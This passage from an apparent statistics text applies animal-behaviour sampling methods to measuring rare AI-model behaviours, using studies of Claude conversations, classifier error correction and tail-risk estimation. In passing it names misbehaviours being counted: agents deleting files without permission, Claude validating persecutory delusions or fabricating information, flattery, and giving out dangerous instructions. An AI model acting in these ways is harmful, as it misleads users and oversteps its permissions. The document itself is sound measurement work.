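Scan sampling is most likely to miss brief acts. If an agent deletes a file without permission once in every 100 runs, and each run has 400 steps, a step chosen at random from a run has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being a deletion. A scan that checks one step in each of 10,000 runs would probably find no deletions, although about 100 of those runs contain one.

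### The values that Claude expresses

Anthropic has published two large scans of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service. Both used language models to read and label the conversations, so the researchers saw grouped results instead of private text. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) looked for values, meaning considerations such as honesty or efficiency that seemed to guide a response. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for exchanges that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

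| | Huang and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 700,000 conversations, 18–25 February 2025 | 1.5 million conversations, 12–19 December 2025 |
| Filter | Kept the 308,210 (44%) that called for interpretation more than facts | Dropped conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those with malicious users |
| Unit scored | The whole conversation | The whole conversation |
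| Labeler | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5, after a screen by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Leading result | "Helpfulness" in 23.4% of the filtered conversations | Severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations |

Both studies covered many conversations from one period, as a scan does, but their labelers read whole conversations instead of excerpts of equal length. Longer conversations therefore had more chances to receive a given label.

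Huang and colleagues found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the filtered conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These percentages don't apply to all of Claude's conversations, because the filter had removed 56% of them. If no removed conversation showed helpfulness, the overall rate would be about 10%, and if all of them did, it would be about 66%. Even within the filtered set, helpfulness made up only about 6% of all the values found, because the labeler found an average of four values per conversation.

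The study's best evidence concerns variation between contexts. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when people asked for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. To rank such links, the researchers measured how far each count exceeded the number expected if values and tasks were unrelated. For uncommon values and tasks, their measure is close to

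$$\frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E}},$$

where $O$ is the observed count and $E$ the expected one. They used it to compare the strength of different links, but it also grows with the amount of data. A value that appears 200 times instead of an expected 100 scores 10, and one that appears 800 times instead of 400 scores 20, although both are twice as common as expected. The scores are good evidence that a link exists, but a poor guide to how strong it is.

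Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labeled the sampled conversations, 91% of which were its own, counting both of its versions. Human reviewers judged that the labels were accurate 98.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues nevertheless warn that a model trained to be helpful may be predisposed to find helpfulness. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first. The results therefore cannot show whether Claude introduced "authenticity" into a conversation or repeated it after the user mentioned it.

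The study's privacy rules create another gap, because the software discarded any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations. The study did find undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations, and used them to identify possible attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. But it can't show that Claude never expressed a rarer value.

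### Conversations that could disempower users

Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation from "none" to "severe". A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot or supplied fabricated information. The rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations.

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the rate by less than 0.005 percentage points. The labeler's mistakes could move it much more. If it wrongly graded one in 5,000 harmless conversations as severe, that would add 0.02 points, about a quarter of the reported rate. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of human ratings, which suggests that large mistakes were rare. But it could still have confused "moderate" with "severe", which could change a rate this small considerably. The screen also dropped just over 10% of the conversations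 with moderate or severe signs of any kind. If it dropped cases of severe belief distortion at the same rate, the true figure would be about 0.084%.

The 0.076% is not the rate at which Claude fabricates information, because the filter removed purely technical conversations, where a model might invent a software function that doesn't exist. The study also excluded people who were trying to cause harm, on the ground that a model should not empower them, so it doesn't show how Claude affects them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them. This estimate assumes that the chatbot's users and behavior resemble Claude's, which the scan could not test.

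About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of use. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers began using Claude, even with no change in its advice about relationships.

The word "potential" matters here because researchers who see only a conversation seldom learn what the user did next. The study's researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, such as a user reporting a step they took because of a conspiracy theory. They consider this figure probably a lower limit, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. They also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not see a belief that grew over weeks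 of separate chats.

Because the labeler read whole conversations, Sharma and colleagues could study change within them. They had a model summarize the conversations with moderate or severe belief distortion and group the summaries into 132 clusters. Most clusters described distortion that increased as the conversation went on. But the analysis included only conversations that had reached at least a moderate level, and a conversation that escalates is more likely to reach that level. The result describes how such conversations tend to develop and does not show that Claude's conversations usually get worse.

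To study change over a year, the researchers had to use a different set of conversations, those on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common in this set, particularly after May 2025. Users choose when to give feedback, so the increase may reflect a change in who gave it or in what prompted them to. Sharma and colleagues list this among the possible explanations and don't attribute the rise to any model. Random scans of all conversations at regular intervals, with the same screen and labeler each time, would remove the effect of that choice.

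## Counting every occurrence and scoring yes or no

Scans tend to miss acts that are rare or brief. In all-occurrence sampling, an observer who cares mainly about such acts ignores everything else and tries to record each one, whichever member of the group performs it. This gives a rate for the whole group, and repeated sessions show whether the rate changes. Altmann thought the method was generally possible only if the observer has an excellent view, the behavior is noticeable enough that no case is missed, and it never happens too often to write down.

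Observers can record every occurrence of only a few behaviors. In Kenya, the Altmanns did so for sexual mounting between adult baboons and for hostile encounters in which an animal vocalized. They could locate an encounter by a scream, but by then it was under way, so many of their notes began with the scream and lacked whatever led up to it. They also couldn't always identify the animals involved. The identified cases give an unbiased picture of who fights whom only if every animal is equally easy to identify. If an observer recognizes large males from behind but not females, the males will seem to do more of the fighting than they actually do.

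### A classifier as the observer

A company can search all of its logs with a classifier, a program (often itself a language model) that reads each response and decides whether it contains a given behavior. Altmann's limit on frequency then no longer applies, because software can record a million cases as easily as ten. The logs also usually show what happened, apart from gaps such as hidden reasoning. It is less certain that the classifier will notice every case. If the behavior has a fixed form, such as a command that deletes a file, a plain text search will find it. But deciding whether the user had permitted the deletion requires interpretation, and the permission may be 30 turns earlier.

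In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automated quality check with human reading of the same test conversations, using their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. In 100 conversations the check reported no failures, while the human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The defects that automated judging missed most often involved several turns, as when the agent lost track of what was in the cart or mishandled the customer's confirmation of an order.

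A language model that judged the conversations had detected many of these problems. Out of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes described trouble with the cart or the confirmation step. But it could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalized its replies. It scored 113 of the 114 problems as faults of tone. The quality check did not use these scores, because it failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Software therefore has to detect a behavior, have a category for it and pass the result to the step that counts it.

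These figures come from one company and cover one agent, and they aren't fully consistent. Zhang and colleagues also credit the check with catching two of nine recurring problems in conversations that seem to be among the 100 it passed. Human reviewers make errors too. In another batch, they raised 147 suspected issues, and a second round of review confirmed only 85.

### Misses and false alarms in a rare count

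A classifier can also flag responses that don't contain the behavior. Let $\theta$ be the true share of responses that contain it, $r$ the share of those that the classifier catches (its recall), and $f$ the share of all other responses that it flags by mistake (its false-alarm rate). The share that it flags is then

$$\theta_{\text{flagged}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this formula to study how labeling errors affect estimates of rule-breaking content on Pinterest, an image-sharing site. They point out that false alarms matter much more than misses when the behavior is rare, because misses can remove only the true cases from the count, while false alarms can come from everything else on the site. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the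 false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged items break no rule. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose 500 of a model's million responses threaten the user, and the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It catches 400 threats and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,500 responses, so the count is about 1,400, nearly three times the true number. If an update to the model removed every threat, the count would still be about 1,000. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat a sudden rise in their figures as suspect until people have checked the items that produced it.

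Anyone who knows $r$ and $f$ can solve the formula for the true share:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{flagged}} - f}{r - f}.$$

Here that gives $(0.0014 - 0.001)/(0.8 - 0.001) \approx 0.0005$, or 500 threats, which is the correct number. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for language models that grade other models. The correction requires a precise estimate of $f$, which is difficult to get. If the company tests the classifier on 2,000 harmless responses and it wrongly flags two, the estimate of $f$ is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%. As $f$ rises across that interval, the corrected number of threats falls from about 1,600 to below zero. The correction also fails when a classifier flags nothing, like the check on the ordering agent, because the formula then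 becomes zero divided by zero.

For a behavior this rare, it is better to have people read all 1,400 flagged responses. If they judge correctly, they will find 400 real threats, which is a lower limit on the total. The 100 missed threats are harder to find because they are scattered among 998,600 unflagged responses, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The company could instead measure the classifier's recall on threats it already knows about. If the classifier catches 40 of 50 known threats, its recall is probably between 67% and 89%, so the total is probably between about 450 and 600.

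That range is trustworthy only if the 50 known threats resemble the rest. If they came from user complaints, they are an ad libitum sample, probably of the most blatant threats, and the classifier will do worse on subtle ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) states that, in general, the test data must represent the population under study and be large enough to estimate both error rates.

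Comparisons between conditions need the same care, because errors in two rates can add up. The paper reports three differences, of +2.3, +7.0 and −16.7 percentage points. If each rate could be wrong by up to five points, each difference could be wrong by up to ten, and only the −16.7-point difference would be sure to keep its sign.

### One-zero sampling

Observers who can't record every occurrence of a behavior sometimes use one-zero sampling. They divide a session into short intervals and mark whether the behavior occurred at least once in each. Researchers developed the method in the 1920s to study children, typically using about 20 consecutive intervals of perhaps 15 seconds each. Primatologists later adopted it widely, and some at the University of Wisconsin called it the "Hansen system". It is the only one of the seven methods in Altmann's summary whose recommended uses are listed as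 "None".

She objected that people treat the scores as counts of bouts or as shares of time, when they are neither. A bout of grooming that starts in one interval, continues through the next and ends in a third gets three marks, while three short bouts within one interval get one, so the number of marks can be above or below the number of bouts. The share of marked intervals is only an upper limit on the share of time spent grooming, because one second of grooming marks an interval just as 15 seconds do. How far it exceeds the true share depends on how long the bouts last, and bout lengths tend to differ between the individuals and behaviors that researchers want to compare.

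Users of the method also pointed out that two observers usually agree on the scores. Altmann replied that observers may agree more when the scores contain less information. Suppose a mother glances at her infant three times in an interval, and each of two observers independently has a 70% chance of noticing each glance. Each observer has a $1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3\%$ chance of seeing at least one glance, so they agree on the one-zero score about 95% of the time, even though the score doesn't show that there were three glances. If they had to count the glances, they would report the same number only about 35% of the time.

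The same caution applies to people and classifiers that label whole conversations. They may agree that a long conversation contains flattery even if each missed most instances of it.

### From empty intervals to a rate

Stuart Altmann and Wagner showed in *Estimating rates of behavior from Hansen frequencies* (1970) that one-zero scores can give a rate under special assumptions. The observer must score events, such as the onset of a scratch, rather than states. The events must also follow a Poisson process, which means they occur at random at a constant rate, almost never simultaneously, and with a probability that doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened.

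If the average rate is $\lambda$, an interval of length $t$ contains $\lambda t$ events on average. For a Poisson process, the probability that it contains none is

$$p_0 = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\lambda = -\ln(p_0)/t$. The observer estimates $p_0$ by dividing the number of empty intervals $n$ by the total number $N$, so the estimated rate is

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{\ln(n/N)}{t}.$$

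If a 15-minute session is divided into 60 intervals of 15 seconds and 30 of them are empty, then $\hat\lambda = \ln 2/15 \approx 0.046$ events per second, or about 2.8 a minute. That makes about 42 events in the session, 12 more than the 30 marked intervals, because some of those intervals probably contained two or more.

The estimate depends heavily on the Poisson assumptions. If the animal scratches exactly once in each marked interval, the true number is 30. If it scratches in bursts of four, each within one interval, the true number is 120. The notes are the same in both cases as in the Poisson case. If no interval is empty, the formula gives no finite rate. Even if the Poisson assumptions hold, to estimate the rate equally well, an observer who scores one-zero here needs about 44% more watching time than one who counts events. Jeanne Altmann accepted the derivation but thought the method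 usually discards too much data. She had also learned that biologists used it to estimate the density of bacteria, with regions of space in place of intervals of time.

### The defense of one-zero scores

Altmann's argument was theoretical, and other primatologists tested the method on animals. Leger (1977), in *An empirical evaluation of instantaneous and one-zero sampling of chimpanzee behavior*, scored chimpanzees by instantaneous and one-zero sampling at 15-second intervals. One-zero scores correlated "very strongly" with the share of time each behavior took up, and moderately with its hourly rate and average bout length. Instantaneous scores showed the same pattern of correlations.

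This is good evidence that one-zero scores can rank a chimpanzee's activities by the time they occupy. But a score that was always double the true share of time would also correlate with it perfectly. The correlations also compared different categories of behavior, some of which presumably took up far more time than others. Altmann worried mainly about comparing individuals on the same behavior, where the differences may be much smaller.

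Other defenders compared one-zero scores with focal and instantaneous sampling of monkeys and argued that mixing rate and duration is an advantage. They reasoned that a mother who touches her infant often and one who holds it for a long time both have a close relationship with it, so a score that reflects both rate and duration is a convenient index of closeness. They also thought it a mistake to judge a score only against actual frequency and duration.

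A short derivation shows what the index contains. Suppose a behavior starts $b$ times per second on average, each bout lasts $d$ seconds, and bouts are far enough apart that no interval of length $t$ overlaps two of them. As with long looks in scan sampling, a bout can begin up to $d$ seconds before an interval and still overlap it, so the expected share of marked intervals is

$$S = b\,(d+t) = bd + bt.$$

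The term $bd$ is the share of time and $bt$ is the rate multiplied by the interval length. So the score does combine duration and rate, but the observer decides how much the rate counts by choosing the interval. Take two monkeys that groom in different ways:

| | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| Bouts per hour | 12 | 3 |
| Length of each bout | 5 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Share of time | 1.7% | 5.4% |
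| Score with 1-second intervals | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Score with 15-second intervals | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Score with 60-second intervals | 21.7% | 10.4% |

B ranks far above A with one-second intervals, level with A at 15 seconds and well below A at 60. Anyone who wants an index of closeness has to justify their choice of interval. It would be simpler to record rate and duration separately, then combine them explicitly.

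Suen and Ary show in *Variables influencing one-zero and instantaneous time sampling outcomes* that, with suitable interval lengths, an observer can recover the number of bouts from the scores and then correct the duration by subtracting that number from the number of marked intervals. With 15-second intervals, each monkey in the table has an expected 16 marks in an hour. Subtracting A's 12 bouts leaves four intervals, or 60 seconds, and subtracting B's three leaves 13 intervals, or 195 seconds, which are the true totals.

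Suen warns in *On the utility of a Post Hoc correction procedure for one-zero sampling* that substantial errors can remain in individual sessions. For instance, A's five-second bouts overlap two intervals only a third of the time. In a given hour, two bouts or six may do so, and the corrected total would be 30 or 90 seconds respectively. The observer also has to know that both the bouts and the gaps between them suit the interval. Altmann argued that anyone who had sampled well enough to know this would usually not need the one-zero scores.

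### Shares of transcripts and repeated tries

Reports on language models often use one-zero scores without calling them that. "The behavior appeared in 20% of transcripts" is a one-zero score whose interval is a whole transcript. The rate of severe belief distortion that Sharma and colleagues found in their scan of Claude conversations is another one-zero score. In one group of conversations in that study, Claude validated a user's belief in being persecuted in 30 to 50 or more exchanges per conversation. Each of these conversations counts as one case, as would a conversation with a single severe lapse.

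OpenAI gives both kinds of score for ChatGPT, estimating that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The share of users is a one-zero score with a week as the interval, so a person with one such message counts as much as a person with 200. The figures imply that an affected user sends, on average, a fifth as many of these messages as the average user sends messages of any kind ($0.03/0.15 = 0.2$). If the average user sends 50 messages a week, an affected user sends about ten that show these signs.

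"At least one success in $k$ tries", a common score on coding tests, is also a one-zero score, and here the interval is a set of $k$ responses. If each response shows the behavior with probability $p$, independently of the others, it fails to show it with probability $1-p$. All $k$ responses fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, the Poisson probability of no events in an interval, here measured in tries instead of seconds. Because this probability depends on $k$, transcripts of different lengths aren't comparable. A model that flatters in 2% of its turns will flatter at least once in 18% of ten-turn conversations and in 87% of 100-turn conversations. If a new version keeps users talking longer, the share of transcripts with flattery can rise even if the rate of flattery per turn stays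 the same.

With several contexts, the formula applies to each one separately. It replaces $p_c$ in the weighted sum for the overall rate, which gives

$$S_k = \sum_c w_c\left[1-(1-p_c)^k\right].$$

Two models with the same rate per response can then have very different scores. Suppose one has a 10% chance of showing a behavior in every context, while the other is certain to show it in a tenth of contexts and never shows it in the rest:

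| | Rate per response | Score with one try per context | Score with ten tries per context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance in every context | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Certain in a tenth of contexts | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For the model with a 10% chance everywhere, ten tries give $1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%$. The other model stays at 10%, because its outcome is the same every time. A researcher who had only single tries could not tell the models apart and would be wrong to predict 65% for both. Working backward from the second model's 10% score on ten tries, a researcher who assumed equal chances everywhere would calculate a single-try rate of $p = 1 - 0.9^{1/10}$, or about 1%, when the true rate is 10%.

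If the behavior is giving out dangerous instructions, anyone who keeps asking the model with the 10% chance will probably get them within ten tries. With the other model, asking again won't help in nine contexts out of ten, but its developer can look for what the remaining contexts have in common. Readers can tell the two kinds of model apart if the researcher publishes how many of the ten responses in each context showed the behavior.

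At-least-once scores are the right measure when one occurrence is enough to matter. Someone who wants a working program can discard nine failed attempts if they can recognize the one that succeeded, and an agent that deletes a database does the damage the first time. Most other questions about how a model behaves depend on how often it does something, which these scores don't show.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

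Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives both kinds of measure for the same transcripts. The researchers had two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other with minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom", and analyzed the words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The copies usually began with philosophy and consciousness, then moved to gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. The researchers call this tendency a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

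For particular words, this is all-occurrence sampling under almost ideal conditions, because the log is complete and a text search misses nothing. These are four of the twelve words in the card's table:

| Word | Average uses per transcript | Share of transcripts | Most uses in one transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.685 | 100% | 553 |
| dance | 60.015 | 99% | 531 |
| love | 52.805 | 95% | 411 |
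| feel | 36.965 | 100% | 96 |

The averages are consistent with 200 transcripts, since each multiplied by 200 gives a whole number, such as 19,137 uses of "consciousness". The one-zero scores barely distinguish the words. "Consciousness" and "feel" both appear in every transcript, although the copies used "consciousness" more than twice as often. "Love" has a lower one-zero score than "feel" but a higher average. A single use in 30 turns is enough for a word to count, so nearly all the common words score at or near 100%.

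The averages have a different weakness, in that a single transcript can inflate them. This is clearest in the card's table of emojis. A spiral emoji appears in only 16.5% of transcripts, or 33 of them, but averages 15.0 uses per transcript. That is about 3,000 uses in total, and 2,725 of them come from one transcript, a number the card confirms is not a typo. Without that transcript, the average falls to about 1.4. An emoji of folded hands has a lower average, 13.1, but appears in 85 transcripts. The one-zero score therefore better measures how widespread an emoji is, while the average and the maximum together show that one conversation contained most of the spirals.

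Neither measure shows how unusual the language is. The twelve words include "every", "always" and "never", which people use in all sorts of conversations. To judge that, a reader would need the total number of words and the same counts for ordinary conversations with Claude. Counting words also doesn't show whether a passage is spiritual, since "dance" may refer to literal dancing.

Whether spiritual themes appear depends heavily on the length of the interval. Most of the conversations had reached them by turn 30. When the copies could end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns, typically before such themes appeared. In automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role, about 13% of interactions entered the same state within 50 turns. The at-least-once formula would not correctly convert that 13% into a rate per turn, because it assumes that turns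 are independent, and this state develops gradually from what the copies have already written.

The card also reports one-zero scores for real use. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between users and an earlier version of Opus 4, and found signs of distress in 1,382 (0.55%) and of extreme happiness in 1,787 (0.71%). At rates this low, false alarms could account for much of the total. A screener that wrongly flagged one conversation in 400 for distress would produce about 620 of the 1,382 cases. One cluster, 3.87% of the happy conversations (about 69 of the 250,000), consisted of enthusiastic philosophical exchanges about consciousness. This count would leave out calmer discussions of the same subject, because the screening was for extreme happiness.

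## How many contexts and how many responses to each

A researcher who can collect only a fixed number of responses has to divide them among contexts. Altmann raised the same question about focal samples, asking whether an observer should watch five males for twenty samples each, twenty males for five samples each, or a hundred males once each. She answered only that the choice depends on how much the observer assumes behavior varies within and between individuals, though a standard formula describes that dependence.

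### The variance formula

Suppose the observer picks $m$ males at random from a large population and takes $n$ samples of each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between the males' true rates, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between samples of the same male. The variance of the estimated average rate is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}.$$

Extra samples of the same males reduce only the second term, which comes from variation within each male. If the males' fighting rates have a standard deviation of two fights an hour, and samples of one male vary around his own rate by the same amount, then 100 samples give a standard error of 0.92 fights an hour when divided among five males, 0.49 among twenty and 0.28 among a hundred. If all males had the same rate, the standard error would be 0.2 under all three plans.

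The first term applies only when the claim extends beyond the males in the sample. If a troop has just five adult males, the observer samples all five, and the claim is only about them, then only the second term remains.

For a language model, contexts replace males and responses replace samples. With a behavior that a response either shows or doesn't, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p_c$ across contexts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_c(1-p_c)$. The two always add up to $R(1-R)$, which is 0.09 for a behavior with an overall rate of 10%. How that 0.09 divides depends on the model. For the two models in the previous section, one with a 10% chance in every context and the other certain to show the behavior in a tenth of contexts, 1,000 responses give these standard errors:

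| Contexts × responses to each | 10% chance in every context | Certain in a tenth of contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 0.95 points | 9.5 points |
| 100 × 10 | 0.95 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 × 2 | 0.95 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.95 points | 0.95 points |

If the researcher tests the second model in ten contexts, there is a 35% chance that none of them triggers the behavior ($0.9^{10}$). The researcher would then read 1,000 responses and report a rate of 0%. There is also a 26% chance that two or more contexts trigger it, in which case the estimate would be at least 20%.

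### Why draw more than one response

For a fixed number of responses, sampling one response to each of many contexts estimates the overall rate at least as precisely as sampling several responses to each of fewer contexts. But single responses can't be used to distinguish the two models in the table, because a context that produces the behavior once could have a $p_c$ of 1% or 100%.

Two responses per context are enough to tell the two models apart. The expected share of contexts in which both responses show the behavior is the average of $p_c^2$, or $R^2 + \sigma_b^2$. With 500 contexts, that share comes to about 5 contexts for the first model and 50 for the second. Sampling this way loses little precision, since the standard error rises from 0.95 to at most 1.3 points.

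Cost is another reason to repeat. If each new context costs $a$ and each response costs $b$, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

responses per context. Suppose an expert charges \$20 to write a realistic scenario, and generating and labeling a response costs 20 cents. If the two variances are equal, the researcher should draw ten responses to each scenario. If nearly all of the variation is between scenarios, one is enough, even though scenarios are expensive.

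### Prompts that are nearly the same

The formula assumes that the researcher drew the contexts independently. A researcher may instead write 50 scenarios and have software make 20 versions of each by changing names and places. That produces 1,000 prompts, but if the model's behavior depends only on the scenario, $m$ is effectively 50. For the model that is certain to show the behavior in a tenth of scenarios, the standard error is then 4.2 percentage points instead of 0.95.

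Most cases will fall between these extremes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two versions of the same scenario. With 20 versions of each, the 1,000 prompts are as informative about the overall rate as

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1+19\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 95 prompts, and even a correlation of 0.05 leaves only 513. Successive turns from one conversation cause the same problem, because they share most of their text.

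Prompts can also be independent and still cover only a narrow range. If a researcher uses a single instruction to have a model write 100,000 questions, each question may be a fair draw from what that instruction produces. The results then support precise claims about questions of that kind but provide little evidence about what users ask.

### How much results change with wording and repetition

Small changes of wording sometimes change behavior, so researchers have to measure the correlation between versions. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose describing a model by the distribution of its responses under fixed conditions. The researcher fixes the task, model, prompt and sampling settings, and runs the prompt many times, starting afresh each time. The researcher groups responses with the same meaning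 into one category, and the share of responses in each category estimates its probability. The researcher then changes part of the prompt, repeats the runs and compares the two distributions.

One of their measures of change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no category in common.

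Their tests used one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked it 50 times at temperature 0.8 to name the best music album ever, with no explanation. It chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* the other 10%. When the prompt said that the user was American, the shares became 36% and 64%, a distance of 0.54. When they didn't restrict the answer to one album, the model wrote ranked lists, usually with *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* ahead and *The Dark Side of the Moon* in third or fourth place. Temperature had much less effect. Raising it to 2.0 reduced the share of answers to the original question that named *The Dark Side of the Moon* from 90% to 82%.

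A second test, which had a correct answer, described a borrower whose debt payments took up 40% of income and gave rules that put such a borrower at medium risk. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for the classification in five ways, 100 times each at three temperatures, and the share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording. Asking the model to review its calculation did not reliably improve accuracy. Under one wording, some responses began with "High risk" but ended with the correct classification. A researcher who scores the first classification would count these as errors, but one who scores the whole text would count every response to that prompt as correct. Variation due to the scoring rule can therefore look like variation in the model.

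Some of the smaller differences Garcia-Lorite and Merino report may be chance. They classify a shift as real when the leading album's share moves by more than 6 percentage points. With 50 runs for each prompt and a true share of 90%, two identical prompts would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The 54-point shift is far larger than such chance differences. Their proposal also describes each context separately and precisely, which amounts to choosing many responses per context (a large $n$) and few contexts (a small $m$). They accept that their results hold only for the model, prompt and settings tested.

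Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, provide far more precise measurements for a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from WildChat, with at most 50 tokens per response, and searched them for seven simple text patterns. Here are the lowest and highest rates for four of the patterns:

| Pattern | Lowest rate and its prompt | Highest rate and its prompt |
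|---|---|---|
| A Chinese character | 0.35% (explain how text-to-image models work) | 10.2% (name the mascot of the Tokyo Skytree) |
| An em dash | 0.36% (list social networking tools) | 7.9% ("what if lightning cures you") |
| The word "ChatGPT" | 0.001% (write a wrestling match) | 0.37% (get an AI to make a video of a speech) |
| "It's not X, it's Y" | 0.0015% ("Please introduce yourself.") | 0.63% (excel in life without genetic gifts) |

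Every rate is based on at least 500 cases, so its standard error is below 5% of its value and the differences are real. The rates understate the spread for "ChatGPT" because the study excluded prompts with fewer than 500 cases, which left only 12 of the 20. The prompts differ in subject as well as wording, so the figures show variation between contexts in general. An estimate of the model's use of "It's not X, it's Y" based on only one of the prompts could be wrong by a factor of 400, however many responses it included.

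### When the behavior never appears

As with repeated tries, the probability that $n$ independent responses contain no case of a behavior with rate $p$ is about $e^{-np}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a behavior doesn't appear in $n$ responses, the researcher can take $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on its rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

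The bound for 1,000 responses is 0.3%. A service with a million conversations a day could therefore still have up to 3,000 cases a day, counting one response per conversation. Lowering the bound to one case a day would take three million responses without a case. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But if it were 1 in 100,000, the service would have about ten cases a day, and a test of 1,000 responses would have only a 1% chance of finding any.

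The bound also depends on the responses being independent. If the 1,000 responses came from ten random contexts and none showed the behavior, the researcher has good evidence about those ten contexts. But up to 26% of all contexts could still trigger the behavior every time, since ten random contexts would all fall outside a group that large about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). If the labeler misses cases, the bound rises too, and with 80% recall it becomes $3/(0.8n)$, or 0.375% for 1,000 responses.

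Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare behavior will occur when people query models billions of times a day. Drawing enough responses to measure such behavior directly often takes too much compute, so researchers have tried to study it with fewer. Some hold the prompt fixed and look for rare responses, while others look for the rare prompts that cause the behavior.

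### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

One approach is to alter the model so that the behavior becomes common, then correct for the alteration. This is importance sampling. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the original model and $q(y)$ its probability under the altered one. From $n$ responses drawn from the altered model, the estimated rate of behavior $S$ is

$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{y\text{ shows }S}\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

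where the sum includes only the responses that show the behavior.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses from the altered model contain profanity, and each is 50,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimated rate for the original model is $0.5/50{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling in a different setting. They studied small models that always pick the likeliest token, and searched for inputs that lead to a rare output. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both methods gave better estimates than direct sampling.

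However, the altered model may produce only some forms of the behavior. If it swears at the user but never quotes a swear word while explaining slang, the estimate leaves out quoted swearing. To measure how serious such omissions are, researchers need a large set of genuine examples, which is why Xun and colleagues drew so many responses.

They kept 21 combinations of prompt and pattern as tasks, with true rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For each task, a method builds an altered model, which must show the pattern in at least 10% of its responses and cost no more than twice as much to run as the original. The researchers then draw 1,024 responses from it and compare those that show the pattern with genuine ones. One of their two measures of the difference is the forward KL divergence,

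$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p_S(y)\,\bigl[\ln p_S(y) - \ln q_S(y)\bigr],$$

where $p_S$ and $q_S$ are the distributions of pattern-showing responses from the original and altered models. It is zero when they match, and it grows when the altered model makes genuine examples too unlikely. The other measure reverses the roles, and grows when the altered model produces examples that the original would hardly ever write.

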